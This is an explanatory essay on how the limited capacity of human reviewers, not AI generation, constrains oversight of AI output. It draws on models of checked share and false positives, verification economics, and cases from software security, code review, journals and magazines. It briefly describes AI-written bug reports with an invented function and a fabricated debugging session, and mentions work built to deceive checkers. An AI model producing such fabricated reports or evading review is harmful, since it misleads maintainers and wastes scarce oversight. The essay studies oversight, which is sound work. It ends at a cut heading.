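# Evaluation capacity as the limit on oversight when AI output is cheap

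## What does it mean for evaluation, not generation, to limit oversight?

People oversee an AI system when they judge its output, directly or with tools they have reason to trust, and can reject or correct it. In software, science and publishing, making something has usually taken much longer than judging it, so a modest number of editors, referees and code reviewers could roughly keep up with the people producing the work. AI systems now write code, papers, bug reports and proofs in minutes. Human review still takes about as long as it did, so the amount of AI work anyone can oversee increasingly depends on the capacity to evaluate it.

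If a software project has five reviewers who each review for eight hours a day and spend an hour on each patch (a proposed change to the code), the team can review forty patches a day. Suppose that is about as many as contributors send, until they start using AI coding agents and send four hundred a day. The reviewers could spend six minutes on each patch. Or they could keep spending an hour on each of forty patches and either leave the other 360 in a growing backlog, reject them unread, including the good ones, or merge them unread. A better coding agent would help only if its patches were also quicker to judge.

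Each patch here is a candidate, meaning a single output that awaits judgement. Papers, bug reports, answers and proofs can also be candidates. A checker is anything that judges candidates, such as a person, a suite of automated tests, another AI system, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate an output. Evaluation capacity is the number of candidates that the checkers can judge to a stated standard in a given time. The standard matters because the team could get through all four hundred patches at six minutes each, but only by lowering the standard for a review. A binding constraint is the resource that limits the result, so that adding more of any other resource helps little. For this project, it is now the reviewers' time.

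Oversight depends on evaluation. If nobody has judged an output, nobody has overseen it, even if it later turns out to be fine, and approval from someone who did not read it only creates a record. Monperrus, who writes on software engineering, expects that in most teams where AI produces more than people can check, reviewers will burn out, cut corners and eventually rubber-stamp. Monperrus's rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and the proposed remedy is to have machines do the checking as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that a person must still check the machine that checks, because accountability rests with a person. However many layers the chain has, it ends with a human reviewer whose capacity is limited.

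With some checkers, evaluation does not limit oversight. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good checker: its acceptances track the truth, running it takes far fewer resources than producing the candidate, and a producer trying to fool it cannot do so systematically. According to the paper, such checkers, which include formal proof verifiers, code execution and the rules of games, exist only in formally grounded domains. Most real queues mix work that such checkers can evaluate with work that needs a person.

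### The checked share

The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a small model of such a mixed queue. Suppose machines can do a share m of the checking at any volume, and people have time for a fraction c of the rest. The checked share is then

m + (1 − m)c.

The fraction c is the available human capacity divided by the product of the number of candidates and the human effort each one needs. If people have capacity to spare, c is capped at 1 and they check everything.

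With m = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of candidates doubles while the staff stays the same, c halves to 0.25 and the checked share falls to 0.4. Doubling from 100 candidates to 200 therefore triples the number left unchecked, from 40 to 120. At ten times the original volume the checked share is 0.24, and it can never fall below 0.2, because mechanical checks cover that share at any volume. The share falls less when m is larger. At m = 0.6 the first doubling lowers it only from 0.8 to 0.7, and at m = 1 volume makes no difference.

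Gan describes the expression as deliberately simple. It leaves out how bad the unchecked candidates are and which ones reviewers choose to check. It also treats each candidate as either checked or not, so it can't represent the six-minute review. And it applies only when volume rises, so a firm that used AI to produce the same forty patches with fewer programmers would see no change.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers whether reviewers could spend less effort on each candidate. Any meaningful check requires inspecting some fraction of the output, so human effort grows in proportion to the output's size. The fraction can shrink as the reviewer comes to trust the agent, and would fall to zero for a perfectly trusted agent. But the experience needed to learn how far to trust the agent also grows with the amount of work. A team can therefore lighten its review only after doing a good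 deal of heavy review, and presumably has to repeat this when a new model replaces the old one.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose now that the team somehow checks everything. Its checker still makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what is in the queue. Call the share of good candidates in the pool the base rate, b. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of good candidates that the checker passes, and f the false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates that it passes. Good candidates that pass make up bt of the pool, and bad ones that pass make up (1 − b)f. The predictive value of a pass, meaning the probability that a candidate is good given that the checker passed it, is therefore

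bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a checker passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. If 200 candidates in 1,000 are good, it passes 180 of them along with 40 of the 800 bad ones, so 82% of the candidates it passes are good. If only 10 in 1,000 are good, the same checker passes 9 of them and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only 15% of the candidates it passes are good. To get back to 82% at this lower base rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

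Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, arrive at the same arithmetic by modelling an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid ones become rarer, and a false-positive rate that was harmless at the start lets in invalid results faster than valid ones. They call this the contamination trap. In their model, wrongly rejecting good candidates only slows discovery, but wrongly accepting bad ones corrupts the store of knowledge, and retraining can then make the system produce more of the same error.

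Volume and composition are separate problems. If reviewers receive ten times as many candidates with the same proportion of good ones, 82% of those that pass are still good, but the reviewers can't keep up. A worse mix at the old volume doesn't overload them, but more of what they pass is bad, and this is easy to miss. The two problems may well occur together, because the effort of writing a patch or a paper used to deter some of the people with little to offer. If a queue of 100 candidates with 20 good ones gains 900 bad ones, the base rate drops to 2%, and with the same checker only about 27% of the candidates that pass are good.

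A more accurate checker can still let through more errors if the volume of work grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency whose applications triple while improved screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), and reporting only the error rate would hide that increase.

### Why unverified work goes out

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) expresses this shortage in prices rather than hours. In its model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost to verify is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's accumulated experience. That time is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. It counts toward the cost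 because the verifier stays responsible until the result is known.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a human wage. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget. The two thresholds sort tasks into four zones:

| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
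| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but doesn't change the cost of verifying them, so tasks in the bottom row move up. Those in the left column, which are cheap to verify, move into the safe zone, while those in the right column become tasks that machines do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms have an incentive to release such work before they can check it. The firm collects the savings at once, while much of the damage from a bad output falls on other people, often years later. The firm bases its verification budget on its own liability, so as that liability approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum. Firms can also free-ride on each other's checking, because it produces precedents and tools that competitors use too. In Gan's model, candidates go unchecked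 because the reviewers have run out of time, whereas here the firm may choose not to hire experts even when they are available. Better experts may not help either, because each judgement costs more if their pay rises faster than their speed.

This is a theoretical paper, and a good deal of its result follows from how computing power enters the equations. In the core model, computing power lowers the cost of generating output but not the cost of evaluating it, so the widening gap between the two is close to an assumption. When the model allows AI to check AI, the cost of evaluation falls too, but Catalini and colleagues add a penalty for errors that the generating and checking systems share. They assume this penalty is large, an empirical claim on which much depends. The account of incentives seems sturdier, because it requires only that checking costs something and that deployers do not pay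 for all the harm.

Evaluation capacity may also shrink. Both papers observe that people learn to judge work largely by doing it, so a firm that gives its entry-level work to machines trains fewer future reviewers. The loss would appear slowly. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the number of senior workers doesn't change until the missing cohort would have reached seniority, and half of the eventual decline takes about two more decades. Gan says this prediction remains untested.

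### Simon's lettuce

The underlying idea appears in a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world, in which the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The blog post *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reprints the passage, which compares information to rabbits. Just as an abundance of rabbits makes lettuce scarce, an abundance of information makes attention scarce, because information consumes the attention of whoever receives it. Simon concluded that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and advised friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them.

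Simon also argued that a new machine or department that handles information relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, an AI reviewer that writes two pages of comments on every patch may leave the maintainers with more to read than before. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that look up sources to support their answers. Retrieval easily turns up many plausible sources, but someone still has to read and cross-check the few that matter.

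In Simon's case, ignoring the surplus is sensible because an unread newspaper does no harm. This works for a review queue only if unread items are also left unused, because an unread patch that goes into the product may do a great deal of harm.

### The case that judging is easier

The strongest objection is that judging work is much easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that judging one candidate is easier because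 it doesn't require searching a vast space of possibilities, as making something does. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that people can often pick out a name from a list when they could not recall it.

Leike's strongest example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This short review is informative, but less so than the 77% suggests, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time.

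There is also evidence from language models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to hard mathematics problems and then check their own steps, with human annotators as the standard. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly. This supports Leike's side, but only modestly, because a model could match its share of correctly written steps just by approving every step.

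Evaluating work is not always easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and that anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, while testing it takes years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a task with many right answers can be easier to do than to check, since the maker can choose an easy instance and the checker must handle borderline ones. Leike lists signatures and encryption as exceptions, and concedes that work built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than honest work. Oversight also usually requires confirming that there are no bugs, which is harder than confirming a particular bug once somebody has pointed to the line.

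Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of it in advance. With an answer key or a thorough set of tests, judging each further candidate takes almost no effort. In Gan's terms, this raises m. It won't work for every task. A reader's comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* distinguishes tasks that merely take a lot of effort to verify from tasks that are hard to verify for some other reason. More reviewers or better tests can deal with the first kind, but they do much less when nobody knows what a right answer would look like.

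Even if Leike's general claim that evaluation is easier than generation is true, reviewers can still fall behind. The claim compares the human effort each task takes, but the review queue depends on how human evaluation compares with machine generation. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, a field can review everything it writes for little more than 1% of its time. If AI cuts the human time behind a paper to one hour, reviewing the paper takes twelve times as much human time as producing it. Reviewing is still easier than writing the paper used to be, but the field can do far too few reviews to keep up.

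A second reply is that people don't need to judge everything beforehand, because faults often appear in use. When a patch breaks the build, the team knows within minutes, and users find many of the bugs that reviewers miss. This evaluation takes the team almost no extra effort, which explains why many organisations manage with light review. But it depends on failures appearing quickly and being easy to trace and undo. Catalini and colleagues cite thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Leike worries about code that may contain a hidden attack, which nobody can safely test by running it. Leike suggests that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

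Two techniques try to take advantage of judging being easier than generating. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to the same question and keeps the one a checker scores highest. Generating extra answers is easy, but how much they improve the result depends on how well the checker can tell better answers from worse ones.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having AI systems criticise one another's answers or by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the aim as supervising AI on hard tasks. These are roughly the tasks where an hour is no longer enough for a reviewer to judge the work.

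## Where has AI output already outrun human review?

The fullest public record comes from software security. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes how many flaws its models find and how many of them people have checked, reported and fixed. In early 2026 it began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The scans produce candidates, which are possible flaws that an attacker could exploit. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, judge how serious the real ones are, and write reports for the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project. The maintainers then decide whether to fix the flaw.

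Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The later stages of the May count cover only serious flaws, while the dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November covers every severity. The two columns below therefore show separate funnels, not growth between the two dates.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws only | 2 November, all severities |
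|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed 17% of all candidates, and maintainers had patched fewer than 2%. Anthropic says the rate-limiting step is human triage, the work of sorting real and urgent flaws from the rest.

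The firms confirmed nearly everything they reviewed, so false positives don't explain this backlog. The 94.2% confirmation rate is somewhat inflated because it includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes serious findings, so a smaller share of the remaining candidates may be real. But even if only half are, thousands of real flaws still await review.

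Of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without review by the outside firms, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Direct reporting informs maintainers sooner, but it leaves them to do the first assessment instead of the paid firms. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. The number of patches is also low because many reports were only weeks old in May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

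Organisations that own the code and pay people to maintain it have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code.

Severity ratings determine which candidates get scarce review time first, so their accuracy matters. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for the security company VulnCheck after Anthropic updated its public ledger in late August. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The comparison covers only a small, published part of the findings, and maintainers are not neutral judges of their own code. Still, the outside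 firms had already disagreed in the same direction in May, when they confirmed as serious only 62.4% of the assessed findings that the model had rated serious.

Garrity also questions what share of the findings are real, because the ledger then held more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, since an entry may be withdrawn merely because an edit created a new one, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But the same page does show that duplicates made extra work for reviewers. Three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because many of the reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of one another.

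### Good reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations, have received a flood of bad security reports and then one of good reports. Their bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, drew more and more false AI-written reports during 2025. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), examines one in the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen and included an invented debugging session. Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

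In March curl went back to HackerOne, the website through which it receives reports. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes submissions that were both more numerous and better than before. Ending the payments may have driven away the people sending junk, but the models were also improving, and curl's experience doesn't show how much each contributed. By late May, reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

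Stenberg calls the large number of good reports a much harder problem than the junk. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function as soon as a search fails to find the function. A plausible report may run to hundreds of lines, and the maintainer has to understand the code, reproduce the fault and work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg said in his October talk that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Fixing the fault is usually quick. At one report a day and six hours per report, assessment alone would take 42 hours a week.

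Many of these reports are accurate about the code but wrong about its security. Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026 recorded seven new reports that week, of which the team confirmed one as a vulnerability. Many recent reports had described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. One week is a tiny sample, but it shows that a queue of sensible reports can still contain few vulnerabilities. Several people also tend to run the same tools and report the same flaw.

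Stenberg's talk includes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer spending half an hour on each would need 1,780 hours to review them all, at a cost of about $128,000. Contrast Security sells security products and so has an interest in such a comparison, but review would cost far more than the scan even at one minute per finding.

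In response, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the month "fine" and the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But the maintainers couldn't ignore reports for good. In October they moved a release up a few weeks because of one significant reported flaw, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 21 lesser flaws fixed alongside it.

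*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) goes further, arguing that these reports no longer deserve special treatment. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language and taught new colleagues that they owed every reporter a prompt answer. Reports once carried rare insight, but maintainers can now run the same models themselves, and sorting through a stranger's reports is about as much work as sorting through a model's output. Valsorda adds that attackers probably face the same triage problem. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while maintainers have to deal with all of them.

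### Code that fewer people read

For ordinary code, the most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are patches submitted for review and then added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The paper compares developers before and after they adopted AI tools with coworkers in the same months, and estimates that AI accounts for at least about a 1.5-fold increase, and perhaps for the whole doubling.

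The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, because the number of developers also rose, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

People were doing more review than before, though these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The company added evaluation capacity, but the human-checked share still fell because the number of pull requests grew faster.

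Human review has also declined in other projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on these pull requests and to 46% on the others. Some of the others probably contain AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

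*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests are low-quality or AI-generated, and those on large projects put the share at nearly a third. The question combined the two categories, so the estimates don't show how many requests are low-quality. Respondents also said that AI helps them work through the queue, cutting their review time by more than 40%.

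### What a flat reversion rate can show

At He and colleagues' company, the thinner review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A reversion happens when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have broken the product immediately, and nothing had replaced their checks, reversions should have risen sharply. They didn't, which is decent evidence that automated review and lighter human review together still caught the obvious failures, or that developers were submitting fewer of them. The data don't show which, because the tools, the code and the review process all changed at about the same time.

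The reversion rate doesn't capture slower damage, such as a security hole that nobody finds for two years or working code that nobody on the team understands. Developers can also repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it, and AI makes that easier. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at this company, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. People who read less code will also find fewer faults in it, so they will have less reason to undo it.

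The rate is also a share, so it can fall while the number of failures grows. Reversions per developer rose 1.4 times. He et al. therefore claim only that quality did not suddenly drop, and leave open whether there were harms that developed more slowly.

### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further downstream. They combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. With all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), the effects were:

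| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits thus came with a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-boosted output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the output Y of a stage is

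Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is what arrives from the stage before and H is human effort. If both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of X raises it only to 1.26. The remaining gains have to come from more human effort, or from AI taking over some of the human's part.

A shortage of evaluation could explain this, but so could the human time needed to decide what to build and prepare a launch, or teams putting more changes into each release. The developers in the study also chose to adopt the tools, which could bias the results, although the matching and several checks reduce that concern.

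Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have found the good ones yet. If the second explanation is right, customers are another group without enough attention to check everything produced.

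The result from He and colleagues is compatible with this one. Both studies find that AI greatly increases pull requests. A firm that judges its programmers by the number of pull requests will see that number double, but may see a much smaller increase in what its customers use.

### More papers, more editors

Academic journals face the same increase with mostly unpaid reviewers. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, studied their own journal, *Organization Science*, using 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to early 2026. They ran the abstracts and reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. To check the program, they looked at its results for the two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. As expected, it rated almost none of the text from that period as AI-written.

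Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. (The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so this doesn't cleanly compare submissions before and after its release.) Papers with more AI writing account for the whole increase, while papers with little or none became less common. Editors rejected 43.7% of the papers in the lowest AI category (scores below 15%) without sending them to reviewers, and 69.6% of those in the highest (above 70%). They invited revisions for 11.9% of papers in the lowest category and 3.2% in the highest.

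The gap in revisions probably overstates the difference in quality. Of the 144 mostly AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 46 (32%) had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because they were recent and still under review. Among low-AI papers, only 6% were still undecided. This doesn't affect the gap in early rejections. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer significant. The link may therefore be due more to differences between the people who submit papers than to the effect of AI on a given paper.

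The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. This kept the load per editor level or lower, although some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. So evaluation capacity can grow, at least at a well-known journal that can call on volunteers. It is doubtful that every journal in a field can do this at once, because they draw on the same scholars. Gartenberg and colleagues also traced 1.9% of the rejected papers that were mostly AI-written to publication in another journal, though never a selective one, compared with 0.8% of the rejected low-AI papers.

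More than 30% of reviews now contain some AI writing, a sign of the strain on peer review. Reviews with more AI writing focus more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper, even after allowing for each reviewer's habits. They had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, possibly because editors were discounting them. If so, editors were left with more of the judging to do.

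AI conferences have grown faster. Gartenberg and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose 75% between 2023 and 2025. The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, counted nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track, up from about 13,000 the year before. The conference also tried out AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. Much of this growth in submissions reflects the field's popularity, and the totals don't show how much came from AI-assisted writing.

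### When polish stops being a signal

Reviewers who are short of time rely on quick clues, and careful writing used to be a good one. A well-made cover letter took effort, and capable or highly motivated applicants made that effort more easily. An employer could learn something from the letter without checking its claims.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job posting. Their data show that employers would pay noticeably more for workers with tailored applications before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards. They then fitted a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications gave employers no information about ability. In that simulation, employers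 hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before AI, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The formula for the predictive value of a pass shows how much a reviewer can lose when AI makes bad candidates well written. Suppose 20% of candidates are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones are well written. A reviewer who passes only well-written candidates gets a pool in which half are good. If AI raises the share of bad candidates that are well written to 80%, the same rule gives a pool in which only 20% are good, the same as picking at random. The reviewer then has to read for substance, which takes much longer.

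Signals don't always disappear in this way. At *Organization Science*, the AI-heavy abstracts had longer words and more jargon and were harder to read than the others, so editors could still have learned something from the prose. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) shows that polish can also stay informative in theory. In its model, able authors produce more substance and more polish, so a reviewer who sees only genuine papers has reason to give polish some weight, and relatively more as it becomes easier to produce. The reviewer should count polish against a paper only when insignificant papers are better polished than the average genuine one and common enough among submissions. But rewarding polish also encourages authors to spend time on it at the expense of the research, so Bichler and Gopal see growing value in journals committing to ignore it.

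### Faster review and longer queues

The same paper works out when AI help with reviewing fails to shorten the wait. If papers reach human reviewers at a rate M, and the reviewers can handle them at a higher rate μ, the expected time in review is

T = 1/(μ − M).

The time a paper spends in review depends on the gap between how many papers a journal can review and how many it receives. At a journal that can review 10 papers a week and receives 8, a paper spends half a week in review. If AI tools raise capacity to 20 a week and submissions stay at 8, the time falls to about half a day. If submissions also rise, to 18 a week, the time returns to half a week, and at 19 it is a full week, twice as long as before the tools were introduced.

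Bichler and Gopal divide submissions into genuine papers (arriving at rate N_v), flawed ones (N_f), and ones that are valid but insignificant (N_m). An AI screen run at intensity r catches a share δ of the flawed papers, and an AI triage tool removes a share ζ of the insignificant ones. Each paper that remains takes human time in proportion to h, which falls as the screen takes over routine checks. For small changes, with reviewers assessing each paper as intensively as before, the wait gets shorter if and only if

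−μ(h′/h)dr + δ′N_f dr + N_m dζ > dN_v + (1 − δ)dN_f + (1 − ζ)dN_m.

Here h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change with r. The left side adds the capacity that AI frees by saving reviewers time (a positive term, because h′ is negative), the flawed papers it newly catches, and the insignificant papers it newly removes. The right side is the increase in submissions that still reach a person. AI therefore has to relieve reviewers of more work than the new submissions add.

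The extra submissions come mainly from papers becoming easier to write. In the model, someone producing weak papers submits one whenever the expected value of reaching human review exceeds the cost of producing it. A better screen discourages these submissions, and fees or caps would also limit them.

Faster review may itself attract submissions, because long waits discourage authors. If speed were the only attraction, the wait could not end up longer than it was at the start, because the extra submissions would stop coming once review was no longer faster. But the number of papers under review could still grow. For example, with capacity at 20 papers a week and submissions at 17.5, each paper waits 0.4 weeks instead of 0.5, but seven papers are under review at any time instead of four. This is still only theory. *Organization Science* received more papers while it was adding editors, but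 its figures don't show that the extra editors attracted them.

Valid but insignificant papers are the hardest to screen out before they reach reviewers, because they contain no errors to detect. Curl's maintainers have the same problem with reports of real bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Bichler and Gopal describe a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies, with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and lower on novelty and significance. A screen for technical errors would pass most papers like these on to a human reviewer.

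## How well do gatekeepers choose from a slush pile?

Publishers received more submissions than they could read closely long before AI could write any. A magazine or journal's slush pile is the unsolicited manuscripts it receives, and its gatekeepers are the people who decide which ones go forward. Usually, a first reader spends a few minutes on each manuscript and rejects most of them, then editors read the rest slowly, often more than once.

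Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, of which 20 are good. A five-minute first read passes 70% of the good stories and 3% of the others, so 14 good ones and about 29 others reach the second round. An hour-long second read passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the rest. The magazine ends up with about 13 good stories and one or two weak ones after about 126 hours of reading, compared with 1,000 hours if every story got an hour-long read.

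The editors will see few mistakes in what they publish, but the first readers rejected six of the twenty good stories. Even a flawless second round could not recover those six, because second-round readers see only what the first readers pass. A more lenient first read, passing 90% of the good stories and 10% of the others, would save about four of them. It would also send 116 stories to the second round instead of 43, adding 73 hours of reading.

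A screening mistake is permanent when nobody checks the item again. For example, if a company merges AI-written patches unless an automated screen flags them, people check only the flagged patches, so the permanent mistakes are the bad patches that the screen missed.

### Clarkesworld's second queue

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld takes stories from anyone. Its editor, Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts 14,805 submissions in 2025, of which 179 (1.21%) reached the second round and fewer still were accepted. Steffen, in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)*, reports the results of each round for another magazine. Of 1,797 stories, the magazine rejected 1,676 in the first round and 55 in the final round, asked for four rewrites and accepted 25. Authors withdrew most of the rest. About 5% of the stories survived the quick first-round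 read, and the magazine accepted 30% of those, so most of the selection happened in the first round.

Who does the first read also matters. Clarkesworld's editors are pickier than its volunteer slush readers, and in 2025 they did more of the first reading, so 20 fewer stories reached the second round than in 2024. Acceptances still rose slightly. The editors may have mostly cut stories that would have been rejected later, although the pile might have held more good stories that year.

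In February 2023 AI-written stories overwhelmed this process. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) reported that 38% of that month's submissions had led to a ban for spam, and on 20 February Clarke closed the magazine to submissions. According to New York Times figures quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, the magazine had received about 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones in a few weeks, compared with the usual 1,100 a month. The total was therefore not far above normal, and Clarke blames the mix of genuine and machine-written stories. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes Clarke rejecting AI detectors because they are unreliable and submission fees because they would keep out too many legitimate authors.

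The magazine reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue. Clarke alone reads that queue and would never let an algorithm make the final decision. If the check flags a genuine story, Clarke returns it to the main queue, usually after a delay of between hours and two weeks, and the magazine has published some of these stories. The check's mistakes can be corrected because a person still reads both queues. This gives Clarke substantial extra work, which grows with the number of stories wrongly flagged. Clarke says the magazine has since coped with surges much worse than the one that closed it.

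Student-edited law reviews, which publish much of American legal scholarship, offer another safeguard against careless rejections because authors send the same article to many journals at once. But the *George Washington Law Review* reported more than 2,500 submissions for eight places in April 2025, and students facing such numbers rely on the author's university and past publications. Gatekeepers correct each other only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and here every journal can reject an unknown author's article for the same reason.

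### Which papers did the medical journals reject?

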